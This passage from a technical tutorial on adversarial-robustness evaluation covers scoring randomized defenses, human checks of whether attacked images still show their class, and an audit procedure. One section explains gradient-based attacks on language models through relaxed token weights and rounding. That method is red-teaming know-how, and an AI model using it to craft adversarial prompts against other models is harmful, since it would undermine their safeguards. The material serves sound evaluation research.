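*An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a rule like the second, with an adjustable threshold. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports average accuracy over ten runs with a 95% confidence interval. The average is usually the better main figure to report, because it needs no threshold and can be compared directly with average clean accuracy. Under any of these rules, scoring must use new random draws. An attack that keeps the most successful of many candidates partly selects for lucky draws, so scoring it on the same draws would overstate its success rate.

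*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) instead fixes the random noise during the evaluation. This prevents chance failures but also changes the model being tested. Lucas and colleagues attacked the diffusion defence DiffPure with Auto-PGD and measured 88% robust accuracy for the random version and 67% when it used the same noise every time. The fixed-noise result would have understated the random model's robustness to that attack by 21 points.

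Lucas and colleagues also describe a threat model in which the first rule is correct. An attacker who can submit the same image many times and needs only one error benefits from every unlucky draw. An evaluator using this threat model should state the number of attempts and test unmodified images the same number of times, to show how many of the errors the attack causes.

### Changes that alter what people see

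An attack can stay within every numerical limit and still make a picture of a horse look like a deer to people. Under the definition of robust accuracy used so far, "deer" is still an error. But if the purpose is to find mistakes that a classifier makes and people don't, counting that image as an error understates robustness.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether attacked images still showed their original class. They used the 2,629 images that their own CIFAR-10 network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench, misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.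 By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object.

Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would average 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. If so, a network that matched human judgement would score only about 90%.

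The study probably overstates how many labels the attack changed. The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which Bartoldson and colleagues report as 25% lower than on the originals. This implies that the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. Some of the 727 may therefore have been unrecognisable or wrongly labelled from the start.

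Checking only the network's errors can raise its score but not lower it. People might also see a new class in some of the 7,371 images that the network classified "correctly", and its answers on those would be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) produced such cases by changing MNIST digits within the norm limit so that people's labels changed but the model's did not. A robust model agreed with people on 60% of the images from an automated attack and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand.

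How rejected images are counted also affects the figure. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, keeps them in the total and counts them as failed attacks. Its label checks lowered the attack success rate for every dataset and model in one set of image tests. The same rule would raise the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to as much as 80.98%, but the rule assumes that no valid adversarial example exists for any rejected image.

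Fort suggests that the same attacked image can fool both people and a strongly defended model. At a lecture, most of the audience mistook an attacked picture of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the model had. This is weak evidence, because the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of answers.

A visible change does not necessarily alter the label. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, but this does not show which object they saw. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people classify photographs altered by an attack with geometric masks, and they averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level.

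One study gives little reason to trust a second robust network to judge attacked images in place of people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust ImageNet models on 1,008 artificial images designed to make other robust models disagree. The models agreed with people's choice between two labels 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement may be higher on ordinary attacked photographs. GPT-4 was no substitute for people either in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, where it labelled only 44% of the attacked images correctly.

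### Relaxed inputs to language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attack cannot change them by small amounts. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gives each position a list of non-negative weights pᵢ, one per token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this average generally matches no real token, so a success there is not a valid attack on text. Rounding to the token with the largest weight discards the other 60%, and the attack may then fail. Geisler and colleagues limit this error with an extra projection that reduces 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.655 in this example and zero for a real token. They also compute the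 loss on the rounded sequence at every step and keep the best rounded result. *K-PGD* avoids averages by projecting onto a real token's embedding after each step. Even a sequence of real tokens may change when the evaluator converts it to text and back, for example if the tokeniser merges two neighbouring tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes this round trip in its rounding step, and an evaluator should count only successes that survive it.

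### Auditing one reported success

Suppose an attack with an l∞ limit of 8/255 reports that a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier now labels a picture of a horse as "deer". The evaluator can check the claim as follows:

1. Load the original and the attacked picture from PNG files as whole numbers. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression alters pixel values.
2. Subtract one picture from the other. The largest difference is 8 levels, so the change is within the limit.
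3. Start a new session, load the complete classifier with its normaliser, and make sure that testing cannot update any of its parameters.
4. Classify each file with 100 new random draws. The classifier answers "horse" on 97 draws for the original and on 21 for the attacked picture.
5. Mix both pictures with others and show them to five people who don't know the classifier's answers. All five call the original a horse, and four say the same of the attacked picture.

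The success is valid. Under the average-accuracy rule, the image adds 0.21, not zero, to the number of correct answers. If the largest difference had been 9 levels, the evaluator would have rejected the success, corrected the attack and rerun it on the image.

A script can run the first four steps on every success, and people need to check only a random sample. In the earlier example, an attack broke 460 of 1,000 images and left a robust accuracy of 44%. If people rejected 6 of 100 sampled successes, about 28 of the 460 would be invalid, and the robust accuracy would rise to at most about 46.8%. With a sample that small, the correction could plausibly be from 1.3 to 5.7 percentage points.
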